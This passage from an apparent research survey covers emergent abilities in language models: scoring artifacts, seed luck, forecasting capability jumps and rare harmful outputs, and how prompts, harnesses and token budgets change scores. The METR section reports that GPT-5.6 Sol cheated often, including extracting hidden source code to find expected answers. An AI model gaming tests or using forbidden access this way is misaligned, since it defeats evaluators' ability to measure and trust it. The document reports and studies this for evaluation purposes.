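Wu and Lo suggest that small models learn misleading shortcuts on hard questions. One MMLU question asks where heat doesn't flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave an average probability of 0.18 to the correct option, "cold to hot without external energy". They gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct if the question asked where heat does flow. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, in which a network's test error falls, rises and falls again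 as the network grows.

Wu and Lo's definition of difficulty may partly explain the opposite trends. They count a question as hard if the models below the threshold did badly on it. Suppose these models only guess, but the probability that they choose option A rises with size from 0.25 to 0.40. Questions whose correct answer is A will look easy, and scores on them will improve. The others will look hard, and scores on them will get worse. If each letter is correct equally often, overall accuracy stays at 25%. When larger models stop favoring A, both trends reverse. The curves would look much like Wu and Lo's, even though the models were guessing throughout.

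Sorting the questions by the results of a separate set of models, or by how often people get them right, would help rule this out. The researchers also applied the same continuous metric to several tasks, which tests the scoring explanation. The jump became a smooth rise on a set of Persian questions, but a sharp rise remained on MMLU and BIG-Bench arithmetic.

The arithmetic result seems to conflict with the smooth curve that Schaeffer and colleagues found for GPT-3, but the two studies scored arithmetic differently. The GPT-3 models wrote out the answer and got credit for each correct digit, while Wu and Lo's models had to choose the right answer from several options. A model that gets a few digits right may still be unable to pick the correct total from a list of similar numbers. Wu and Lo also combined models from many developers, so their results reflect differences in training data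 and design as well as scale.

### Luck in training at each size

The plots in Wei and colleagues' paper have one point for each model. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that this can make a gradual change look sudden. They trained models of the same size with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and other random choices in training. On some tasks the models fell into two groups, those that acquired the skill and those that didn't. As size increased, the share that acquired it rose continuously.

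To see how strong the effect can be, suppose a model scores 95% if it acquires a skill and 5% if it doesn't.

| Size | Models that acquire the skill | Average score over many seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 20% | 23% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 80% | 77% |
| 16 | 95% | 90.5% |

The average never rises by more than 27 percentage points from one size to the next. But a researcher who trains one model at each size has a 72% chance of seeing a single jump from 5% to 95%. In another 27% of cases, a larger model does worse than a smaller one, and the researcher might blame the model's size for what was bad luck.

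Zhao and colleagues saw this on multiple-choice questions, grammar tests, and artificial tasks that test whether a model can handle longer inputs than it trained on. Improvement with size could be smooth or sudden, depending on the seed. The pattern remained with a continuous loss, so this explanation is separate from that of Schaeffer and colleagues. Each successful model has something that the unsuccessful ones lack, even though the chance of success changes smoothly with size.

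Their results are also consistent with another kind of sudden change, because the split into two groups can itself appear abruptly at a certain size, well before most models succeed. Training many small models could then give an early warning, since a few would happen to acquire the skill first. Developers can afford many training runs for small models but not for the largest ones, which they usually train once.

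Luck is unlikely to explain the MMLU result. In Du and colleagues' study, models of three sizes began to score above chance at about the same loss, which would be unlikely if the improvement depended on luck in each training run. Luck could still explain abilities seen in only one large model, such as PaLM's success on Word in Context.

### Which jumps survive a change of metric

The evidence differs from task to task, and some tasks have never had a suitable test.

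| Task | Result with a continuous or partial-credit score |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 arithmetic, written answers | Smooth, but with only four models (Schaeffer and colleagues) |
| LaMDA, multiple-choice tasks | Smooth Brier score, which may partly reflect less extreme guesses (Schaeffer and colleagues) |
| Persian questions | Smooth across 56 models (Wu and Lo) |
| BIG-Bench arithmetic, choosing an answer | Sharp rise remains (Wu and Lo) |
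| MMLU | Sharp rise remains (Wu and Lo); flat until a loss of about 2.2, then a gradual rise (Du and colleagues) |
| C-Eval | Flat until a loss of about 2.2, then a gradual rise (Du and colleagues) |

The strongest evidence that a sudden gain is more than a product of scoring comes from MMLU. Two groups found the same late improvement using different models and continuous metrics, and one of them had closely spaced checkpoints. But it is only well established that performance stays flat at first and starts improving late. The finest-grained measurements show a gradual rise after that, so the very large jumps in the Gopher and Chinchilla results are probably due largely to the lack of models at intermediate sizes. For written arithmetic, the evidence suggests that digit accuracy improves steadily, though nobody has shown that the models learned the method of calculation equally steadily.

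### What theorists still dispute

Part of the remaining disagreement is about what has to change suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues look for a break in the error rate per token and assume, for their illustration, that it follows a single smooth power law. Caballero and colleagues instead describe performance with several power laws joined at breaks, where the ability itself starts to improve at a different rate. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that both explanations could be true for different abilities. They also say that the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, in which networks learn skills one at a time, is a very interesting hypothesis that deserves more study.

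Alpay and Alakkad (2026) try to fit both accounts into one theory in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*. They prove that a thresholded score can jump without a jump in the model's underlying confidence. If the remaining doubt shrinks as 1/λ^α, where λ is scale, an answer that must get k parts right needs k^(1/α) times the scale of an answer with one part. With α = 1/2, an answer with four parts needs 16 times the scale.

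Alpay and Alakkad also tested a few recent language models on problems whose answers a program can check. When an answer had several parts, exact-match scores stayed near zero until one model succeeded, while a graded score rose smoothly. Their theory suggests that letting a model revise its answer using the checker's feedback can help show whether a threshold comes only from the scoring rule. Feedback can remove that kind of threshold if the model can act on it, but it does not close a real gap in arithmetic ability. The experiment is limited evidence about scale because the apparent jump depends on a single model. They also say that their theorems do not imply that every benchmark jump is artificial.

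## Predicting a jump from smaller or earlier models

Forecasters have warning of a steep rise in ability if they can predict it from smaller models or from earlier checkpoints of the same model. Prediction is easier when the score has already started to rise. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI successfully made this kind of prediction for GPT-4 across a thousandfold increase in computation. If every existing model still scores at chance, forecasters have no trend to extend and need some other measurement.

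### From computation to loss, and from loss to score

The usual method predicts the loss first and then converts it into a score, because loss follows a smoother curve than task scores do. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, use a version that they credit to Bhagia and co-authors. Apart from the sign of k, it is

L(C) = A/C^α + E

score(L) = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here C is the training computation, L is the loss, and E is the loss that no amount of computation removes. The score curve is S-shaped, starting at b, the score from guessing, and climbing to b + a as the loss falls. L₀ is the loss at the midpoint of the climb, and k sets how steep the climb is. A forecaster fits both curves to small models, then uses the first to predict the large model's loss and the second to predict its score from that loss.

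The loss itself can be hard to predict from very small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained language models with 4 to 268 million parameters, using many combinations of training settings such as the learning rate. With only 4 combinations per model size, they saw no scaling law. The law was clearly visible with 64 and accurate with 256. Small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A random search would need 37 attempts at the smaller size and 10 at the larger to have a 95% chance of finding such a combination. A developer who tries only a few combinations could easily mistake poor tuning for an effect of scale.

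Converting loss into a score causes more trouble. Suppose each question on a test has four options, so b is 25%, and suppose a is 50% and k is 20. Small models with losses of 2.6, 2.5 and 2.4 should all score 25.0% whether L₀ is 2.0 or 1.8. But a larger model with a loss of 1.9 would score 69% if L₀ is 2.0 and 31% if it is 1.8. The forecaster can't tell from the small models' scores which to expect. Even a forecaster who knows the curve needs a very accurate estimate of the loss, since an error of 0.02 near the midpoint changes the predicted score by 5 percentage points.

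### Why test scores stray from the trend

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict partly because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how a score is calculated, from the model's raw probabilities to its final accuracy. They used five model families and a dozen well-known tests, and measured how closely the result for each question tracked training computation.

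On ARC Challenge, a set of science exam questions, the correlation between computation and the raw probability of the correct answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. After the probabilities were rescaled so that the listed options added up to 1, that was true for only about 40%. Converting the result into a Brier score made little difference, and converting it into accuracy weakened the correlation further. A continuous metric therefore doesn't restore predictability if it depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

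In the paper's example, a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the correct option out of four. It answers correctly if the other three get 0.2 each, but wrongly if one of them gets the remaining 0.6. A larger model can also miss a question that a smaller one got right, even though it gives the correct answer a higher probability. For example, the probability of the correct answer might double from 0.1 to 0.2 while that of one wrong option rises from 0.05 to 0.3. These changes don't cancel out over many questions, because accuracy depends on which option has the highest probability on each one.

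Schaeffer and colleagues suggest predicting the probability of each wrong option separately. This might work, because they found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as computation increases. But for a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has shown that such forecasts would be accurate enough.

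*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and co-authors and found that the score followed a simple function of the loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, larger models did worse, or improved and then declined, or showed no clear trend, or gave very noisy results, or improved suddenly.

The remaining 61% is therefore not the share of tasks with jumps. The 39% describes how well a curve fits existing results, not how often forecasts succeed. A curve that fits the results from small models well can still miss a bend that appears in larger ones.

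The trend also depends on details of the experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, improved smoothly in one research project and rose and fell in another. The two projects trained on some of the same data but used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer options. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one project because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie, Hu and Cho present their result as a description of current practice and say that better techniques may make such forecasts more reliable.

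### Choosing between two datasets

Some forecasts succeed because the question is easier, such as which of two training datasets will produce the better large model. To study this question, Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds each, for a total of 1,050 models. For each of the 300 possible pairs of datasets, they checked whether the dataset that did better with a small model also did better at 1 billion parameters.

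Ranking the datasets by the average accuracy of models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better dataset in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Much smaller models were enough when scored with a continuous metric, the probability of the correct answer. This metric got more than 80% of comparisons right on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag (a test of choosing plausible endings) and two programming tests, MBPP and HumanEval, with 0.01% of the computation used for the target model. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so computation grows with the square of model size, and 0.01% corresponds to a model with about 10 million parameters.

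On the programming tests, the small models solved almost none of the problems, so their accuracy gave very little information about which dataset was better. Partial credit was more informative, because the small models gave higher probabilities to correct programs when their training data was more suitable. On two mathematics tests, scoring the small models by probability instead of accuracy did not help predict the large models' accuracy. It helped only when Magnusson and colleagues also judged the large models by the probability of the correct answer.

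On several of the multiple-choice tests, the total probability of all the options, right and wrong, worked about as well as the probability of the right one. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that this total may measure how familiar a model is with the subject. Familiarity may be enough to rank datasets even if the small model can't answer the questions.

But this does not predict when a jump will come. Suppose one dataset is better than another at every model size, and models trained on either start solving a task at about 500 million parameters. An experiment with 10-million-parameter models could rank the datasets correctly without showing any sign of the rise at 500 million. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight versions of scaling-law forecasting, including the two equations above, and none was a more efficient way to choose datasets than ranking them at one model size.

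### Measuring how well a model follows an expert's solution

A model that can't solve a problem may still recognise many of the right steps when someone else writes them. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) measure this in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They give the model a solution written by an "expert", which in their experiments was another language model, and look at the model's prediction for each next token. For example, they record whether the expert's token was among the model's five most likely, and how uncertain the model was. Combining ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens gives 80 proxy metrics, and they choose among these using results they already have.

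One experiment ranked 18 reasoning models on difficult tests in mathematics, science and programming. Combinations of proxy metrics, chosen without using results from those tests, had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the models' actual scores, compared with 0.36 for the loss on ordinary web text. On the 25 datasets from *DataDecide*, the best proxy metric identified the better dataset in over 85% of pairs, using about 0.001% of the target computation.

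Another experiment comes closer to forecasting a rise in ability. Patel and colleagues used checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, an open language model, to predict its accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests after 1.4 million steps. They compared forecasts from a proxy metric with forecasts from the loss and from the amount of training. The table gives the average error and four of the ten results, in percentage points.

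| Test | Error using proxy metric | Error using loss | Error using amount of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of all ten tests | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The proxy metric more than halved the average error, but it was the best predictor on only five of the ten tests. Patel and colleagues call it comparable to the best method on the other five, which is hard to accept for ARC Easy and OpenBookQA. Each error also comes from a single final checkpoint, so some of the near-perfect results may be luck.

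All these forecasts are for later training of the same 7-billion-parameter model, so they don't show that the method would work for a larger one. On the harder reasoning tests, Patel and colleagues extrapolated the proxy metrics with small errors but did not use them to forecast accuracy. A forecaster could use a smooth proxy metric to predict a jump only if they also knew the value at which the model starts solving problems.

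### Fine-tuning small models to bring the rise forward

Snell and colleagues tried to predict that starting point using only models that still scored near chance. When they fine-tuned models on a task, scores began to rise at a higher loss, meaning in weaker models. With more fine-tuning data, the rise began in even weaker models. They measured this shift for different amounts of data and extrapolated to the case of no fine-tuning, where the model sees only a few solved examples in its prompt.

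They describe the score as flat until the loss L falls below a point E, and rising in a straight line after that:

score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

The point E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

The table shows how this works with invented values of k = 0.02, α = 1.5 and C = 1.8.

| Examples (D) | Loss at which the score starts to rise |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.30 |
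| 1,500 | 2.20 |
| 500 | 2.11 |
| 5 (in the prompt only) | 1.84 |

A developer whose best model has a loss of 2.0 can observe the first three rises by fine-tuning weaker checkpoints. From those three points, the developer can calculate k, α and C and predict that models given five examples in the prompt will start to improve at a loss of 1.84. In practice the measurements are noisy, and Snell and colleagues fit all the scores at once.

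They tested the method with OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The four tasks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. They fitted the curves to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model and used the larger models to check the predictions. All four predictions were within 0.1 of the loss at which scores actually started to rise.

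To see how early the method works, they removed the most advanced checkpoints from the fit. On MMLU, they could still predict the rise when the first model to show it had used 4.3 times as much training computation as the best model in the fit. The ratio was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. Forecasts from still earlier checkpoints missed by more than 0.1. One GSM8K forecast failed even though a forecast from earlier checkpoints had succeeded, probably because of noise.

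A forecast that counts as a success could still be off by 0.1 in loss, which is a factor of two to three in model size. Snell and colleagues also fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 2 models to predict when the family would start solving APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of them. They predicted that scores would start to rise at a loss about 0.15 lower, which the family's scaling law converts to about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. If lowering the loss by 0.15 takes 4.6 times as many parameters, lowering it by 0.1 takes between two and three times as many. Nobody can check the APPS forecast, because Meta did not train a larger LLaMA 2.

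The method predicts where a rise begins, but not how steep or high it will be. It also needs training examples of the task and a small model that improves when fine-tuned on them. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as acting as an autonomous agent. They don't know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has or helps it learn a new one faster.

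### Behaviour too rare for a test to catch

A dangerous behaviour can also seem to appear suddenly when the model hasn't changed. A developer may test a few thousand prompts and find nothing, then release the model to users who send millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the small test to estimate the risk after release. For each prompt, they calculate the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer will show the behaviour, instead of recording only whether it did. This probability can be well above zero even for a prompt that the model nearly always refuses.

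Most of the risk usually comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, describes how the highest value in a sample tends to grow with the size of the sample. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). If the top 1/n of prompts have scores above ψ, then for large n

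log(1/n) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n. Under this formula, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The most dangerous one has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, and the tenth most dangerous, one in a million. These are the thresholds for the top 1/1,000 and the top 1/100. Their base-10 logarithms are −4 and −6, so the factor is 2/3. In the formula, a is about −5.7 and b is about −19.5. The table continues the pattern.

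| Number of prompts | Logarithm of highest probability | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 6.5% |

If the developer samples one answer to each of the 1,000 test prompts, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is about 0.02%. For a million prompts, adding up the probabilities implied by the fitted line gives about 1.3 expected cases, or a roughly 70% chance of at least one. Multiplying the test risk by 1,000 gives only a 16% chance, because it ignores that a million prompts include some far more likely to produce the behaviour than any in the test.

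Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on Anthropic's Claude models, using prompts that asked for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

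Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate from the model's token probabilities, but a user could get the same information in different words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and searched them for keywords, and the forecasts were still fairly accurate. They also applied the method to multiple-choice questions about seeking power and avoiding shutdown.

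The forecasts were tested over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, so extending them to billions of prompts is untested. They also require the test prompts to come from the same source as the prompts the model receives in deployment. An attacker who keeps changing a prompt until it works violates this requirement, and the forecast may then be far too low.

The highest probability in the table is a typical value, and the actual highest depends on which prompts users send. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the same branch of statistics to estimate the chance that at least one prompt will exceed a chosen danger level. If one prompt in 100,000 exceeds that level, 100,000 random prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one that does.

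### What a forecast has to start from

Each of these methods replaces a flat score with a measurement that already varies between prompts or between small models. Without such a measurement, there is nothing to extrapolate. In the idealised parity network, for example, a forecast would have had to be based on the weights.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) uses models' internals to forecast induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Part of the mechanism is an attention unit that attends to the previous token, much like the first layer in Sanford and colleagues' construction for k-hop induction. Howe trained 30 small transformers that were identical except for their random seeds. They acquired induction in almost exactly the order in which they formed this unit, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The unit typically formed 975 steps before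 the model acquired induction, or about 15% of the training run.

The same signal can also give false alarms. Howe blocked the development of induction and designed an artificial language in which looking at the previous token was useful for other reasons. The unit still formed, so the simple rule wrongly predicted induction in all ten runs. A stricter rule based on more of the mechanism gave no false alarms, but researchers understand the mechanisms behind few abilities of large language models this well.

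A forecast based on model size alone can give only a range of times for when a training run will learn a skill, because the timing also depends on chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares ten training runs of Pythia models at each of several sizes. Some of the smallest models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, while all ten runs succeeded at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. Larger models learned such skills earlier on average, but the time varied from run to run.

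A forecaster also has to specify in advance which ability to predict. Snell and colleagues needed training examples of each task, Patel and colleagues needed solutions to the task, Jones and colleagues needed a way to recognise the harmful answer, and Howe needed to know part of the mechanism. A developer would have none of these for an ability that nobody has thought of.

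## Tests that miss what a model can already do

A model that scores near chance on a test may already have the ability being tested. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found this in small image generators and measured how long it lasted.

### An ability that ordinary prompts did not reach

Researchers trained diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, to draw coloured circles. Each training picture came with numbers that gave the circle's colour and size. The training pictures included large red, large blue and small red circles, but no small blue ones. To draw a small blue circle, a model has to learn that colour and size can vary separately. A second network checked whether each generated picture had the right colour and size.

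At first, a model asked for a small blue circle drew something close to one of the kinds it had seen. Park and colleagues strengthened the request in two ways at checkpoints throughout training. They added or subtracted the component for a concept such as "blue" inside the network, or they exaggerated the colour in the prompt, for example by raising its blue value from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowering red and green from 0.4 to 0.3. Both methods produced small blue circles in all five training runs from about step 6,000. With ordinary prompts, some runs succeeded only at about step 8,000, and others never did. The delay was about 2,000 steps in the successful runs, a quarter of the training needed before ordinary prompts worked, and is unknown in the others.

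Neither intervention worked before about step 6,000, although both pushed the picture towards blue just as hard then, which suggests that the push alone did not produce the later successes. Park and colleagues also took the prompt-reading part of the network from the end of a successful run and put it into earlier checkpoints. With this change, ordinary prompts began to work at about the same step as the interventions. The models had apparently learned to draw the circle before they learned to connect the request with it.

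The delay was longer with photographs of faces. The training data included no women with hats, and ordinary prompts still failed to produce any after 2 million steps. Interventions began to produce them at about 500,000 steps, so a test with ordinary prompts would have missed the ability for three quarters of the run.

In these experiments, the ability appeared suddenly, and the usual test missed it when it did. These two claims are often conflated, but the experiments support both. However, the models were small and each concept had only two values. The evidence for language models is weaker. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports a case in which a model's token probabilities and inner layers showed an ability that its written answers did not, and adds that this may not be common. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simpler case, in which a model can't produce the answer format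 that a test requires but still gives the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one.

### How much elicitation changes a score

Testers of language models usually improve the prompt, fine-tune the model, give it tools, or allow more attempts and more computation. They rarely intervene directly inside the network. Better prompts can help a great deal. Park and colleagues note that models did poorly on several BIG-Bench tasks until other researchers asked them to write out a chain of thought. Fine-tuning can help as much. Curth and colleagues found that small models could learn this way to solve stories they had previously failed to solve. The recent measurements below leave the models' parameters unchanged, so they don't show what fine-tuning would add.

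McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how computation and repeated attempts affected the performance of six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They raised the limit on tokens per run, let a model submit up to 999 answers, and summarised older parts of the conversation when it grew too long. The table gives average gains in percentage points. The two columns of gains overlap because a model with more tokens can also submit more answers.

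| Test | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Gain from raised limit | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
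| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The gains on the two programming tests were small partly because the limits were already generous. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on 12 problems and varied widely between models.

The gains from repeated answers warrant more caution. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most of the tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the model was told after each one whether it was right, and 9.3 points when it was not told. Part of the 25.2-point gain therefore came from this feedback, which a user with an unsolved problem may not have.

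More computation has helped most clearly in cybersecurity. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, this time horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

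A tight token limit affects long tasks first, because they take more tokens. AISI found that the number of tokens needed grows as human working time to a power between about 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. The token limit can be mistaken for a firm limit on ability. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones did, so a test with a fixed limit may miss more of what models can do as they improve.

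Results for the harness, the software around the model, are more mixed. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three harnesses on questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with a simple loop of reasoning and acting, and 84% with a harness that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer. This 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those runs are counted as failures. The simple loop also had different tools, including a web browser instead of a search tool. The two more elaborate harnesses shared one set of tools and helped Opus about equally, so the tools may explain much of the gap. A more elaborate harness can also lower scores. On the easier questions, the smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did worst when it had to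 write a complete plan first.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found no clear gain from using the harnesses that developers sell for programming. It tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, and compared each with the same model in METR's own general-purpose harnesses. Claude Code beat METR's harness in 50.7% of resamples of the data, and Codex did so in 14.5%. Raising the token limit for Opus in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the result.

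METR's result is consistent with the larger effects, because its harnesses were already good and its limits already high. Elicitation adds most to a test that started with little of it. Starace cites an earlier result by Pimpale and co-authors, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of programming problems with low elicitation and 62.2% with high. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that changing the harness moved pass rates by at most 8 points but changed the tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40. Under a tight token limit, a difference in token use that large could also affect scores.

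### One model with two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the model's results with two different harnesses. The rows show different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

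| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and used compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, less than the $26,098 for the run that scored 62.7%, so a larger budget does not explain the higher score.

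OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the problem in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize ran both Astra tests itself.

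It is not clear how much each setting contributed to Astra's gain. With reasoning effort set to none, the gap was still 61.5 points, even though there was presumably little hidden reasoning to keep. In that case, the handling of the game's history may have mattered more.

Astra's parameters were the same when it scored 62.7% and 99.9%, so the gap can't be a jump in the model. Comparing different models across harnesses creates a false jump. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness.

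### One set of runs with three time horizons

In METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the harness stayed the same and only the scoring changed. METR (2026) estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, using software tasks that take people from minutes to many hours. METR counts exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden method as cheating, and Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with this harness. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

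| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The rule for scoring cheating can change the estimate. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks. It cheats on four, and of the other six it solves three and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those attempts are discarded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. So 16 hours is beyond the model's horizon under the first rule, exactly at it under the second, and within it under the third.

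Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model finished the work properly, but it may miss ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task without cheating. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it never did. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

METR considers none of the three values robust. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. If someone plotted earlier models under METR's usual rule and Sol under the most generous one, the chart would show a jump to 24 times the 11.3-hour figure, although Sol itself had not changed.

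### Whether a better harness adds the ability

One objection is that a rich harness supplies some of the ability being measured, rather than revealing what the model can already do. The Next Web argues that the 99.9% score came from an "assembled system", whereas OpenAI sells a model. ARC Prize also separates the two, using its Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions and its Provider Adapter to show how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it.

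OpenAI replies that it trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction and uses both in ChatGPT and Codex. A test without them measures a configuration that most users never use. This is a good argument about what to expect after release, but it doesn't show where the ability comes from.

The answer depends on what the harness contributes. Retained reasoning contains only what the model itself worked out, so it is hard to call it outside help with the game. A tool that looks up facts, however, can supply information the model lacked. In *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark on judging scientific ideas, accuracy on one group of questions rose from near zero to about two thirds when models could use tools to consult a fixed collection of evidence. The models could evidently use the evidence, but they may not have known the answers without it. ARC Prize treats a third harness, which lets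 Astra write and run its own programs, as a test of the model and its tools together.

Giving the same help to a weaker model is a useful check, much like Park and colleagues' attempts to intervene before step 6,000. If the harness alone explained the high score, the weaker model should do nearly as well. Sol reached only 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, while Astra scored almost 100% with similar features. The comparison is loose, because Sol played the public games and Astra a semi-private set, and the two harnesses may differ in other ways. Still, it suggests that memory features alone aren't enough to solve the games. The Next Web also reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia, so a more specialised harness may make up for a larger difference between models.

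A developer who wants to know whether the model itself suddenly improved needs to use the same harness in every test. To find out what people will be able to do with the model, the developer should test it with the tools and memory those people will have.

### What a failed test can establish

A failed test shows that a particular model did not succeed with a particular prompt, harness, set of tools and budget. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that omits these conditions is really a claim about the test's configuration. How far the result generalizes beyond that configuration depends on how hard the testers tried to get the model to succeed.

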